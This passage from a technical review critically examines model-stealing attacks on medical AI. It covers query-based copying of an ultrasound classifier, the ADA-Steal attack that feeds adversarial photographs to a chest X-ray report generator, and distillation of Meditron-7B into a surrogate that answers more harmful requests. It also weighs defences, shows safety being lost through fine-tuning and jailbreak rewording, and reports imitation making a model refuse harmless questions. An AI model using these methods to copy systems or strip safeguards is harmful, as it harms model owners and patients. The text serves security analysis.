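Raj and colleagues tried 11 combinations of attack and network design. The table shows results for six of them, along with those for the victim model and two radiologists. Sensitivity is the share of malignant images identified as malignant, and specificity is the share of other images identified as not malignant. ResNet50 is an older image network, and DeiT is a transformer, a newer design.

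| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (RadFormer) | 90.16% | 92.86% | 90.00% | – |
| Radiologist A | 70.00% | 70.70% | 87.30% | – |
| Radiologist B | 68.30% | 73.20% | 81.10% | – |
| ResNet50, random queries | 66.39% | 61.90% | 85.00% | 71.31% |
| ResNet50, random queries and QueryWise | 71.31% | 81% | 80% | 74.59% |
| ResNet50, k-Center queries | 71.31% | 71.43% | 87.50% | 68.85% |
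| ResNet50, k-Center queries and QueryWise | 72.95% | 81% | 79% | 80.33% |
| DeiT, random queries | 71.31% | 78.57% | 81.25% | 74.59% |
| DeiT, random queries and QueryWise | 77.05% | 90% | 76% | 77.05% |

The second stage improved both accuracy and agreement in all five pairs that Raj and colleagues tested, but the gains were small in absolute terms. On the 122-image test set, the surrogates classified between one and seven more images correctly. The most accurate surrogate was still 13 percentage points less accurate than the victim.

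The surrogate with the highest agreement with the victim was not the most accurate one. It matched the victim on 98 images but was right on only 89, so the two models made the same mistake on at least nine images. The victim made only 12 mistakes, so this surrogate had copied at least three quarters of them. That makes it a poor choice for a competitor but useful to someone planning to exploit the victim's weaknesses.

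### Does the copy beat radiologists?

Raj and colleagues emphasise that their best surrogate outperformed the radiologists, with 77% accuracy against 70%. The radiologists' scores come from *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset. The dataset's test set has 122 images (31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant), and biopsies confirmed the labels.

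A score of 77.05% means 94 correct images out of 122. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 84%, so it includes Radiologist A's 70%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the images as independent, and the full dataset has nearly six images per patient. The surrogate is also the best of 11 on these same test images, and choosing the winner afterwards tends to flatter it. Five of the 11 scored below 70%. A comparison image by image might separate the surrogate from the radiologists more clearly, but the paper doesn't include one. (The radiologists' percentages fit a total of 120 images better than 122, so two may be missing from their results.)

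The accuracy figures also cover three classes, so calling a normal gallbladder benign counts as an error. Sensitivity and specificity measure only how well the model separates cancer from everything else. *Surpassing the Human Accuracy* gives the radiologists' accuracy on that simpler question as 81.6% and 78.4%. The surrogate's sensitivity and specificity imply that it was right on 38 of the 42 malignant images and 61 of the 80 others, an accuracy of 81.1%, so it no longer leads Radiologist A. The same calculation for the DeiT surrogate without QueryWise gives 80.3%, a difference of one image.

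The surrogate missed fewer cancers than Radiologist A (4 versus about 12) but raised more false alarms (19 versus about 10). Many doctors might prefer the surrogate's errors for a cancer this deadly, but the table isn't enough to determine which is better overall. The radiologists also judged each image without any other information about the patient, which is unusual.

An ordinary ResNet50 also beat these two radiologists. Basu and colleagues trained it on 1,133 images with biopsy-confirmed labels, and it scored 76.2% on the same test. The best ResNet50 surrogate scored 72.95%. The attacker came within about three points of ordinary training without any expert labels, which is a better measure of what they gained than the comparison with the radiologists. The labelled images are public in this case, so a real attacker could have trained on them instead of stealing the model, but that wouldn't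 be possible if a company kept its training data private.

### The COVID-19 classifier

The second victim model classified lung ultrasound images as COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia or healthy. Raj and colleagues trained it on a public dataset of 2,116 images. For the attack, they again used 5,000 queries, with 13,032 images from another public collection as proxy data.

| Model | Accuracy | COVID-19 images correct | Agreement with victim |
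|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.91% | 83.43% | – |
| Random queries | 65.97% | 40.13% | 70.59% |
| k-Center queries | 65.55% | 57.32% | 68.49% |
| Random queries and QueryWise | 63.87% | 33.12% | 71.22% |

QueryWise had the lowest accuracy of the three surrogates and the highest agreement with the victim, but neither difference is large. The percentages fit a test set of 476 images. If that is the size, QueryWise agreed with the victim on three more images than the plain random attack did and classified ten fewer correctly. More seriously, it missed two thirds of the COVID-19 images. A model that called every image healthy would be about 49% accurate, so none of the three surrogates comes close to replacing the victim.

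A reviewer asked why surrogates with higher agreement often did worse on the other measures, and the published reply did not address the question. Part of the reason may be that copying the victim's mistakes raises a surrogate's agreement but not its accuracy. This cannot explain much, because the victim is wrong on only about a tenth of the images.

### Is 5,000 queries a small budget?

The paper appeared at MICCAI, a conference on medical image computing that publishes its reviews. One reviewer disputed the claim that the attack works with a "limited" budget, because 5,000 is a large number for most medical imaging datasets. Raj and colleagues replied that attacks on general image models need millions of queries, and that the images used in their attack are easier to collect because they need no labels. The reviewer raised the paper's score slightly but still recommended rejection.

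The comparison with millions of queries applies only to some attacks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that *Knockoff Nets* needs thousands of queries, while later attacks that generate their own artificial images need millions. The reviewer's point is reasonable by the standards of medical data, since the attacker sent RadFormer more than four times as many images as its standard training set contains.

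An attacker could collect 5,000 images from far fewer than 5,000 patients. All the gallbladder queries came from 64 videos averaging about 250 frames each, so an attacker with a modest collection of recordings could assemble a similar set. Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle. Orekondy and colleagues put the price of general image services at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, or $5 to $10 for 5,000, though a specialised medical service could charge much more.

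Finding suitable images may be harder than paying for the queries. The gallbladder videos come from largely the same research group as the victim's training data, and may resemble that data more closely than anything an outsider could find. Another reviewer noted that the most valuable targets are probably specialised models for which few public images exist, and asked how QueryWise would perform with far fewer queries. The reply included no results for a smaller number.

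A classifier with three possible diagnoses is much easier to copy with few queries than one with hundreds of possible answers. Raj and colleagues also attacked a classifier of 200 bird species, using 5,000 queries and only the top labels, and their best surrogate scored 20.21%. On the same dataset, Orekondy and colleagues had reached 66% to 70% with 60,000 queries and full probabilities.

### Defences that alter the answers

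A company can try to ruin the attacker's training data by changing the probabilities its model returns. Raj and colleagues tested three such defences. Maximum Angular Deviation (MAD) chooses changes that push the surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Adaptive Misinformation (AM) gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike the victim's normal inputs. Gradient Redirection (GRAD²) steers the surrogate's training in a direction the defender has picked.

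Raj and colleagues had to test the defences on a simplified version of RadFormer, because the defences require computing gradients through the victim, which isn't possible with the original. They also tested the defences only against ordinary attacks, not QueryWise. Entropy, in the table below, is another method for choosing queries.

| Model | Accuracy with no defence | With MAD | With AM | With GRAD² |
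|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 89.34% | 80.32% | 88.52% | 86.88% |
| Surrogate, random queries | 75.40% | 78.68% | 62.29% | 69.67% |
| Surrogate, entropy queries | 74.59% | 64.75% | 65.57% | 75.40% |
| Surrogate, k-Center queries | 70.49% | 72.13% | 72.95% | 79.50% |

Each defence hindered at least one attack and appeared to help at least one other. The k-Center surrogate became more accurate under all three defences. MAD also made the service worse for honest customers, because it lowered the victim model's accuracy by nine percentage points.

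Raj and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One possible reason is that an attacker who receives only the top label never sees the altered probabilities. The defence can affect that attacker only by changing the label, and a wrong label also misleads any clinician who receives it. AM can limit this damage by giving most of its false answers to unusual queries, but ultrasound frames from a public dataset may look too normal to trigger it reliably.

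Chance probably accounts for some of the variation too. The test set again has 122 images, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The nine-point improvement with k-Center under GRAD², a defence designed to harm the copy, suggests that they vary a good deal.

One reviewer argued that the paper overstated its case by saying the defences failed, since some of them did reduce the surrogate's accuracy. AM is the strongest example. It lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 13 percentage points under the random attack and nine under the entropy attack, while the victim misclassified only one more test image. These results don't show that altering the victim's answers is useless, though a company could not rely on AM because an attacker can switch to k-Center queries.

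## Copying a chest X-ray report generator without medical images

In the attacks on the gallbladder and lung classifiers, the victim model answered with one of three labels, and the attacker had suitable ultrasound images to send. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes ADA-Steal, an attack that has neither of these advantages. It copies a model that writes chest X-ray reports, using queries that start out as everyday photographs.

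### Why a report is harder to copy than a label

A report generator is a multimodal language model. It takes an image and a written instruction, and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a report y with L tokens, given an image x, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

The model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token outputs, while the gallbladder classifier had only three possible outputs. Real reports use only a small part of the vocabulary, and the surrogate has to learn that part from the victim's answers.

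*Knockoff Nets* copied a retinal classifier using everyday photographs, which worked because a classifier has to grade whatever it receives, and every grade helps the attacker. A report generator can instead respond to almost every photograph with the same few sentences about a healthy chest. Shen and colleagues found that photographs mostly produced simple, repetitive reports, few of which mentioned a disease, so a surrogate trained on those reports has few examples of how the victim describes an abnormal chest.

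A report contains more information than a label. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits, whereas a report gives the surrogate dozens of words to learn from. That may help explain why ADA-Steal used only 1,500 queries, compared with 5,000 for QueryWise and 60,000 for the retinal classifier. ADA-Steal's surrogates are also large pretrained models, so they don't have to learn English from the victim.

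### The attacker's knowledge and objective

The attacker can send the victim model any image and read the report it returns, but doesn't know the model's design, training data or vocabulary and doesn't see the probabilities it assigns to words. The instruction is the same for every image, and the model always gives the same report for the same image.

The attacker wants a surrogate S that writes reports like those of the victim V. For a set D of query images, ADA-Steal's objective is

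$$\min_{\theta_S,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[L\big(S(x),\,V(x)\big) + L\big(V(x+\delta),\,\bar{y}\big)\Big]$$

The first loss is small when the surrogate, with weights θ_S, reproduces the victim's report. The second is small when adding noise δ to the image makes the victim generate something close to ȳ, a target report that describes more disease. Each loss sums −log p over the tokens of the desired text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so a token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

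The attacker can't minimise the second loss directly because it can't compute the victim's gradients. ADA-Steal computes gradients on the surrogate instead and relies on the noise having a similar effect on the victim.

### How ADA-Steal works

Shen and colleagues used CheXagent, a chest X-ray model from Stanford University, as the victim. The attacker first sends it 500 photographs from CIFAR-100, a public collection of pictures in 100 everyday categories, and trains the surrogate on the reports CheXagent returns.

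To get more varied text, the attacker next asks Zephyr-7B, an open language model, for examples of normal and abnormal descriptions of the airway, breathing, heart, diaphragm and everything else on a chest X-ray. The attacker assembles a target report, using an abnormal description for each category 80% of the time, a normal one 10% of the time, and the surrogate's own description the remaining 10%. Zephyr never receives an image, so the target report is unrelated to what the photograph shows.

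The attacker then alters each photograph with the fast gradient sign method, using the target report as the desired output. They send the altered photographs to the victim and train the surrogate on the new reports. In one example, the victim reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes for an altered photograph of a mushroom. Because the surrogate trains on the victim's reports, mistakes in Zephyr's text don't enter its training data directly. The attack reaches its limit of 1,500 queries in three rounds of 500. All the experiments ran on a single graphics processor.

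To bring the surrogate's output closer to the target report, the attacker has to move each pixel against the gradient of the loss. The formula that Shen and colleagues print moves pixels along the gradient instead, as does the one in Zhuang (2025), *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models*, a dissertation by one of the paper's two lead authors. That would raise the loss and push the output away from the target. This is probably a misprint, since the stated objective is to lower the loss. However, if the code also moves pixels along the gradient, the target text doesn't guide the images in the way the paper describes.

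Shen and colleagues also ran the attack without Zephyr's text. It still outperformed *Knockoff Nets*, and including the text improved the results further. They attribute the victim model's more confident and varied reports to the noise.

ADA-Steal thus uses an input-level technique to steal a model. Unlike the dermatologist in the insurance example, this attacker has no patient to misdiagnose and only wants to collect a wider range of the victim model's output. The noise doesn't have to be invisible, because no doctor will look at the image. The main experiments set ε to 0.2, ten times the limit that Finlayson and colleagues used, if both measure pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

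### How to score a report

Two good radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words, so a generated report can't simply be marked right or wrong like a classifier's answer. Shen and colleagues compared each generated report with the radiologist's original using three automatic measures, with all scores multiplied by 100.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context and matches the most similar words, so a synonym can count as a match. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadMatch* that such measures penalise paraphrases and still miss factual errors.

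RadGraph is meant to measure the clinical content. For *RadGraph* (2021), radiologists marked up 500 reports, and the researchers trained a model to mark up new ones in the same way. The marks cover two kinds of entity, body parts and observations, and label each observation as present, absent or uncertain (*Toward expanding the scope of radiology report summarization to multiple anatomies*, 2022). Relations connect the entities, for example showing where an observation is located or which word modifies it.

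*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (2022) describes how to turn these marks into a score. If A is the set of marked items in the generated report and B is the set in the radiologist's report, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes three versions. The simple version requires an entity's text and label to match, the partial version also checks whether the entity has outgoing relations, and the complete version checks the type and target of each relation.

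Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the left lung, and the model wrote "There is no left pleural effusion". The sentences have seven and six words and share five in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / 13, or 77 out of 100. RadGraph would probably mark four entities in the radiologist's sentence (small, left, pleural, effusion) and three in the model's. "Left" and "pleural" match, but "effusion" doesn't, because it is present in one sentence and absent in the other. The simple score is 2 × 2 / 7, or 57, which is lower than ROUGE-L but still over half marks for a reversed diagnosis.

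### What the surrogates scored

Shen and colleagues tested two surrogates. One, Idefics, is a general-purpose model with 9 billion parameters. The other, CheXagent*, is CheXagent with its medically trained language model replaced by the ordinary version of Mistral-7B. The test images were 3,858 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, part of which the victim had trained on, and 590 from a smaller collection, IU X-ray.

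| Model | MIMIC-CXR: ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph | IU X-ray: ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (CheXagent) | 26.5 | 53.0 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 58.7 | 26.1 |
| Idefics, before the attack | 14.6 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 11.2 | 0.3 |
| Idefics, *Knockoff Nets* | 20.2 | 45.3 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 48.1 | 14.0 |
| Idefics, ADA-Steal | 23.2 | 49.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 19.4 |
| CheXagent*, before the attack | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
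| CheXagent*, *Knockoff Nets* | 23.2 | 43.7 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 48.3 | 22.0 |
| CheXagent*, ADA-Steal | 24.7 | 44.5 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 52.5 | 25.8 |

ADA-Steal beat *Knockoff Nets* on every measure, but the older attack achieved most of the same improvement. On MIMIC-CXR, *Knockoff Nets* raised Idefics's RadGraph score by 11.8 points, and ADA-Steal raised it by 3.1 points more than that. Unaltered photographs were therefore more useful than the repetitive reports generated from them would suggest. The paper gives a query budget for ADA-Steal but not for *Knockoff Nets*, so some of the difference could be due to extra queries.

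These scores compare the surrogate's reports with a radiologist's rather than the victim's, so they resemble accuracy, not agreement with the victim. They therefore don't show how useful the copy would be for preparing further attacks on the victim, a danger the paper warns about.

When Shen and colleagues attacked a weaker model, Med-Flamingo, the Idefics surrogate scored higher than its victim on ROUGE-L (17.2 against 12.8) and BERTScore (23.4 against 20.9) but lower on RadGraph (1.2 against 2.7). Idefics had a higher ROUGE-L than Med-Flamingo even before the attack, so outscoring the victim is weak evidence of clinical skill.

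### Is the victim worth copying?

A RadGraph score of 20.7 out of 100 is within the normal range for report generators. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) lists scores from about 19 to 33 for several others on IU X-ray, with some differences in the test images. The victim's 26.1 is in the middle of that range. Scores also depend heavily on the image collection. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), CheXagent scored 5.5 on another set of chest X-rays, where the best model reached 23.8.

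A report generator with a low RadGraph score can still be commercially useful if a radiologist corrects its drafts. *CheXagent* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 8-billion-parameter model that Shen and colleagues attacked. Five radiologists compared its descriptions of 20 X-rays with a physician's and rated the physician's higher. Chen, Varma and colleagues later built a smaller version with a RadGraph score of 26.6 on MIMIC-CXR. In *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024), trainee radiologists who started from its drafts finished their reports in 100 seconds on average, compared with 156 seconds when writing from scratch.

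### Did the surrogate learn to find disease?

The Idefics surrogate reached 75% of the victim's RadGraph score on MIMIC-CXR, but results in the paper's appendix suggest that it learned far less than that about disease. Shen and colleagues ran the reports through CheXbert, software that checks a report for 14 labels such as pneumonia or a fracture. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only when a model reports most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The last column is for a "report" that just repeats the word "The".

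| Finding | Victim | *Knockoff Nets* | ADA-Steal | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 69.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Enlarged heart | 65.4 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Fluid in the lung (oedema) | 55.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collapsed lung | 27.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Pneumonia | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.3 | 51.3 |
| Overall (micro-average of all 14 labels) | 43.2 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 17.1 |

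Shen and colleagues left CheXbert out of their main results because the meaningless text got a better overall score than either surrogate. That is a good reason to distrust the overall score, but the result comes almost entirely from one label, because CheXbert tends to detect medical devices in text it can't parse. Without the labels for devices and "no finding", the average over the other 12 labels is 26.2 for the victim, 3.5 for ADA-Steal, 1.2 for *Knockoff Nets* and 0.2 for "The". On that measure, ADA-Steal improved on the older attack, but its surrogate got only about an eighth of the victim's score and scored zero on seven of the 12 abnormalities, including pneumonia.

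A surrogate can score much higher on RadGraph than on CheXbert because RadGraph also gives credit for correctly stating that a finding is absent. Most chest X-ray reports contain several such statements, and a model can often get them right by repeating standard phrases, with little use of the image.

Such a model has a particular advantage on IU X-ray, where most patients are healthy. Corbière and colleagues compared report generators with a fixed report that describes every chest as normal. On IU X-ray, the fixed report made 0.38 clinically significant errors per patient, and the best of ten current models made 0.37. The gap was wider on MIMIC-CXR, where patients are sicker, at 2.53 against 2.08. Shen and colleagues attribute their better results on IU X-ray to its small size and lack of variety, which would make it easier to imitate. They did not test a fixed normal report, so it is unclear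 how much of the 19.4 or 25.8 on IU X-ray depended on skill at reading X-rays.

### The surrogate with a medical image encoder

In the paper, the surrogate CheXagent* nearly equalled the victim on IU X-ray, with a RadGraph score of 25.8 against 26.1, but it included part of the victim model from the start.

CheXagent has an image encoder that turns an X-ray into numbers, a language model that writes the text, and a small network that connects them. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder, and then the connecting network, on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR and two other medical collections, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19. Replacing only the language model leaves all of this medical training in place. CheXagent* scored close to zero before the attack probably because Mistral had never learned to use the encoder's output, and the victim's reports could teach it to do so.

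CheXagent* uses the victim's encoder, which an attacker with only black-box access wouldn't have. This also contradicts the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's design. The CheXagent* results are therefore weak evidence that a model can be stolen without medical data, though they may be relevant when a company builds a private product around a public image encoder. Idefics is the fairer test, and its RadGraph scores were about three quarters of the victim's on both collections.

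### Why did real X-rays make worse queries?

Shen and colleagues also varied the attack's starting images. They expected real X-rays from the victim's training collection to show the best result an attacker could achieve. The table gives RadGraph scores for Idefics with ε = 0.05, so its CIFAR-100 row differs from the main results.

| Starting images | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 14.1 | 22.3 |
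| 10% X-rays, 90% photographs | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| Half X-rays, half photographs | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| X-rays only | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Random noise | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The X-rays did much worse than the photographs. Shen and colleagues think the adversarial noise distorted the X-rays, so they no longer resembled real ones. They say random images failed because, although varied, they had no connection to medicine. This explanation is odd because photographs of mushrooms, which also have no connection to medicine, worked.

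The table doesn't show that photographs are better queries than X-rays, because the paper reports no test of X-rays without the noise. In *Knockoff Nets*, the victim's own training images were better queries than photographs. The table may only show that ADA-Steal's noise is harmful when the attacker already has suitable images.

The results are also sensitive to the amount of noise. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered Idefics's score by 1.5 points on MIMIC-CXR but raised it by 2.9 on IU X-ray. The paper gives a single score for each setting and doesn't indicate how much it would vary across repeated attacks.

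Working without medical images is a stricter condition than a real attacker would face with chest X-rays, since large collections are public.

### Defending a report generator

Shen and colleagues tested no defence against ADA-Steal, and Zhuang's dissertation adds none. Shen and colleagues argue that defences which alter a model's outputs, like those Raj and colleagues tried on the gallbladder classifier, are unsuitable for medical reports. A classifier's owner can distort the probabilities without changing the top label, so a doctor who needs only the label is unaffected. But a doctor reads the same report text that an attacker copies, so changing it to mislead the attacker can also mislead the doctor.

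Research on watermarking illustrates the danger. A watermark slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can recognise the text as machine-made. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Rieff, Staab and colleagues tested five kinds of watermark on 18 models answering medical questions. The models mostly chose as many correct answers as before, but their explanations got worse. One watermark made Lingshu-7B, a medical model that reads images, produce 39 more invented terms per 100 questions. Errors included a non-existent antibiotic and "Pentaprazole" for the stomach drug pantoprazole. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) also found that watermarks reduce factual accuracy, and its two remedies only partly restored it. Watermarks aren't even meant to make text useless for training, so a defence with that aim could easily do more harm.

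*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) is such a defence. It changes the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word, so that the model's written-out reasoning is bad training material for a copy. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a setting that lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40% also lowered the protected model's accuracy by about 20%, a loss no hospital would accept.

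Newer methods are designed to spare honest users. The defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) acts only when it detects a suspicious query, and then changes the style of the text while aiming to keep the answer correct. If it mistook a hospital for an attacker, the change could still be a nuisance, since the trainees who tested CheXagent's drafts edited about a third of them for style. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) leave each answer as it is but coordinate the randomness between accounts, so that an attacker who combines several accounts learns less. They tested this on images, mathematics and code. It would not protect the victim model in ADA-Steal, which has no randomness to coordinate.

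A company could check the queries instead of altering the reports. Rejecting anything that isn't a chest X-ray might stop ADA-Steal as published and would have little effect on doctors, who have no reason to send the model photographs of mushrooms. Zhuang's dissertation tests a similar idea against a different attack, on models that control simulated robots. When the victim responded to inputs outside its normal range with random actions, the surrogate's performance on one robot fell from 98% of the victim's to zero. Rejecting other kinds of images would not catch an attacker who sends ordinary chest X-rays.

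## Copying a medical language model for about $12

Developers may train a medical language model to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker who copies the model by asking it ordinary questions may never see a refusal. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested whether a copy made this way would still refuse. They conclude that the copy inherits the model's medical skill but not its safety. Their results show an unsafe copy, but give little evidence that it learned its medicine or its unsafe behaviour from the original model.

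### How the attack works

The victim was Meditron-7B, an open medical model with 7 billion parameters. Jahan and Sun treated it as a commercial service and used only its answers. They sent it 48,000 questions from four public medical question sets. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the same question would always get the same answer. To make the surrogate, they trained Llama-3 8B, a general-purpose open model from Meta, on a random 25,000 of the question-and-answer pairs.

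As with the image classifiers, the attacker imitates the victim's answers instead of recovering its parameters, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider impractical for a model with billions of them. The training minimises this loss:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L_i} -\log p_\phi\big(y_{i,l} \mid y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,l-1},\,x_i\big)$$

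ADA-Steal trained its surrogate with the same kind of loss. Here x_i is a question instead of an image, y_i is Meditron's answer (L_i tokens long) instead of a report, and φ stands for the weights being trained. The loss has no term that rewards refusal, and the questions were unlikely to make Meditron refuse.

Jahan and Sun used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. In this attack, B had 8 columns and A had 8 rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the attacker trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

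The queries and answers totaled 27.8 million tokens, and training took 16 hours on one graphics processor. Jahan and Sun estimate the cost at $12 but give no breakdown. If the full $12 went to tokens, the price would be 43 cents per million.

### How close was the copy?

Jahan and Sun compared the models' answers to medical questions they kept out of the training set. They used BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, and cosine similarity, which turns each whole answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Token overlap is a simpler measure of shared wording. Identical answers score 1 on all three.

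| Answers compared | BERTScore | Cosine similarity | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and Meditron | 0.416 | 0.348 | 0.041 |
| Untuned Llama-3 and Meditron | 0.495 | 0.320 | – |
| Surrogate and untuned Llama-3 | 0.541 | 0.509 | 0.214 |

Training the surrogate, Llama-3, on Meditron's answers made it less similar to Meditron by BERTScore, although cosine similarity rose slightly. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun cite a BERTScore of 0.541 as the surrogate's similarity to Meditron, but their table lists 0.541 as the surrogate's similarity to untuned Llama-3.

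The paper also doesn't report how many medical questions the surrogate answered correctly, or how often it chose the same answer as Meditron. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the attacker got any medical skill for the $12.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from GPT-4.1. After 500 queries, the two models agreed on 62.3% of questions in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. They would have agreed on some of these without any copying, since Llama could already answer some medical questions correctly. In *MapSteal* (2026), expanding a set of 40 starting questions raised a small surrogate model's accuracy in medicine by only 1.59 percentage points.

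### Answers to harmful requests

For the safety test, Jahan and Sun wrote 50 harmful requests in ten categories, including drug misuse, self-harm, unproven treatments and biological weapons. Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. The percentages in the paper's abstract come from these 50 requests. A second test used 5,000 requests written by another language model.

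| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 handwritten requests | Unsafe answers to 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (victim) | 33 (66%) | 48.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, untuned | 23 (46%) | 47.7% |
| Surrogate | 43 (86%) | 65.3% |

The test used only fifty requests, but the surrogate's result is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard labeled the surrogate's and Meditron's answers differently on ten requests, and the surrogate's answer was the unsafe one every time. If the two models were equally unsafe, ten disagreements would all go the same way in about one test in 500. The surrogate and untuned Llama-3 got different labels on 22 requests, and the surrogate's answer was the unsafe one on 21 of them.

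The 5,000 requests are rewordings of a smaller set. The language model produced about 100 versions of each original request, and Jahan and Sun kept those that an automatic check judged harmful. The surrogate was still the least safe of the three models, but Meditron was barely different in safety from untuned Llama-3, so it is an odd example of a safe model that lost its safety through copying.

Jahan and Sun also report that the surrogate's unsafe answers were more likely than Meditron's to contain specialised advice, such as medical instructions (64.4% against 47.5%). These percentages seem to have been calculated from the wrong totals, because the totals in the paper's table match the numbers of safe answers. Dividing by the numbers of unsafe answers gives 52% for the surrogate and 50% for Meditron. The surrogate gave more unsafe answers than Meditron, but about the same proportion of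 them contained specialised advice.

In another test, a program kept rewording 100 harmful requests until they worked better on Meditron. The surrogate then gave unsafe answers to all 100. Jahan and Sun give no success rates for Meditron or untuned Llama-3, so this test cannot show that the surrogate was easier to manipulate than either model.

### Why did the surrogate become less safe?

Jahan and Sun argue that the surrogate could not learn to refuse because its training data contained no refusals from Meditron. This may explain why it learned no new caution from Meditron, but not why its unsafe answers rose from 23 to 43.

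The surrogate may have picked up some of its behaviour from Meditron, which itself gave unsafe answers to 33 of the handwritten requests, or two thirds. Jahan and Sun assume that Meditron was trained to be safe, and they report that it gave a substantive answer to only seven requests (14%). For both figures to be right, at least 26 answers must have counted as both a refusal and unsafe, perhaps because they combined a warning with usable information.

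Another possibility is that the fine-tuning itself caused the damage, regardless of who wrote the answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety, and that the choice of examples matters. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school maths problems and answers unrelated to medicine or refusals made two models substantially less safe, including Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B.

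Jahan and Sun's experiment cannot separate the effect of stealing a model from the effect of fine-tuning one. They could have separated the two by also training Llama-3 on the same 25,000 questions with answers from another source, such as medical experts or a different model. If that model had also given about 43 unsafe answers, the damage would have had little to do with Meditron. If it had stayed near 23, something in Meditron's answers would be the likelier cause.

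Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) come close to such a control in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, though with general-purpose models. They trained small models on a public set of harmless instructions. One version of each model learned only from the set's reference answers, while the other also learned from a larger "teacher" model, with half the weight on the teacher's predictions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on two safety tests.

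| Model | Safety test | Before training | Reference answers only | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

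All three models became less safe when fine-tuned without a teacher. Adding a teacher made almost no difference for Qwen but made Llama much less safe on HarmBench. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore cause much of the safety loss, and imitating another model may add to it. The comparison with Jahan and Sun's attack isn't exact, because these models learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible word, while Jahan and Sun's attacker saw only the finished text.

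The models usually lost less of their safety when the training examples were plain text, without the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The results above are for examples with those markers. Jahan and Sun don't say which format they used.

Imitation can also make a model too cautious. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a model trained to imitate a reasoning model refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5% before the training. It also produced toxic text in response to 20.3% of harmless prompts, up from 17.7%.

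If fine-tuning is the main cause, Meditron's developers could not prevent an unsafe copy by teaching Meditron to refuse more often. Someone who wanted an unsafe medical model also would not need to steal one, since they could train an open model directly on harmful answers.

### Detecting the attack in query traffic

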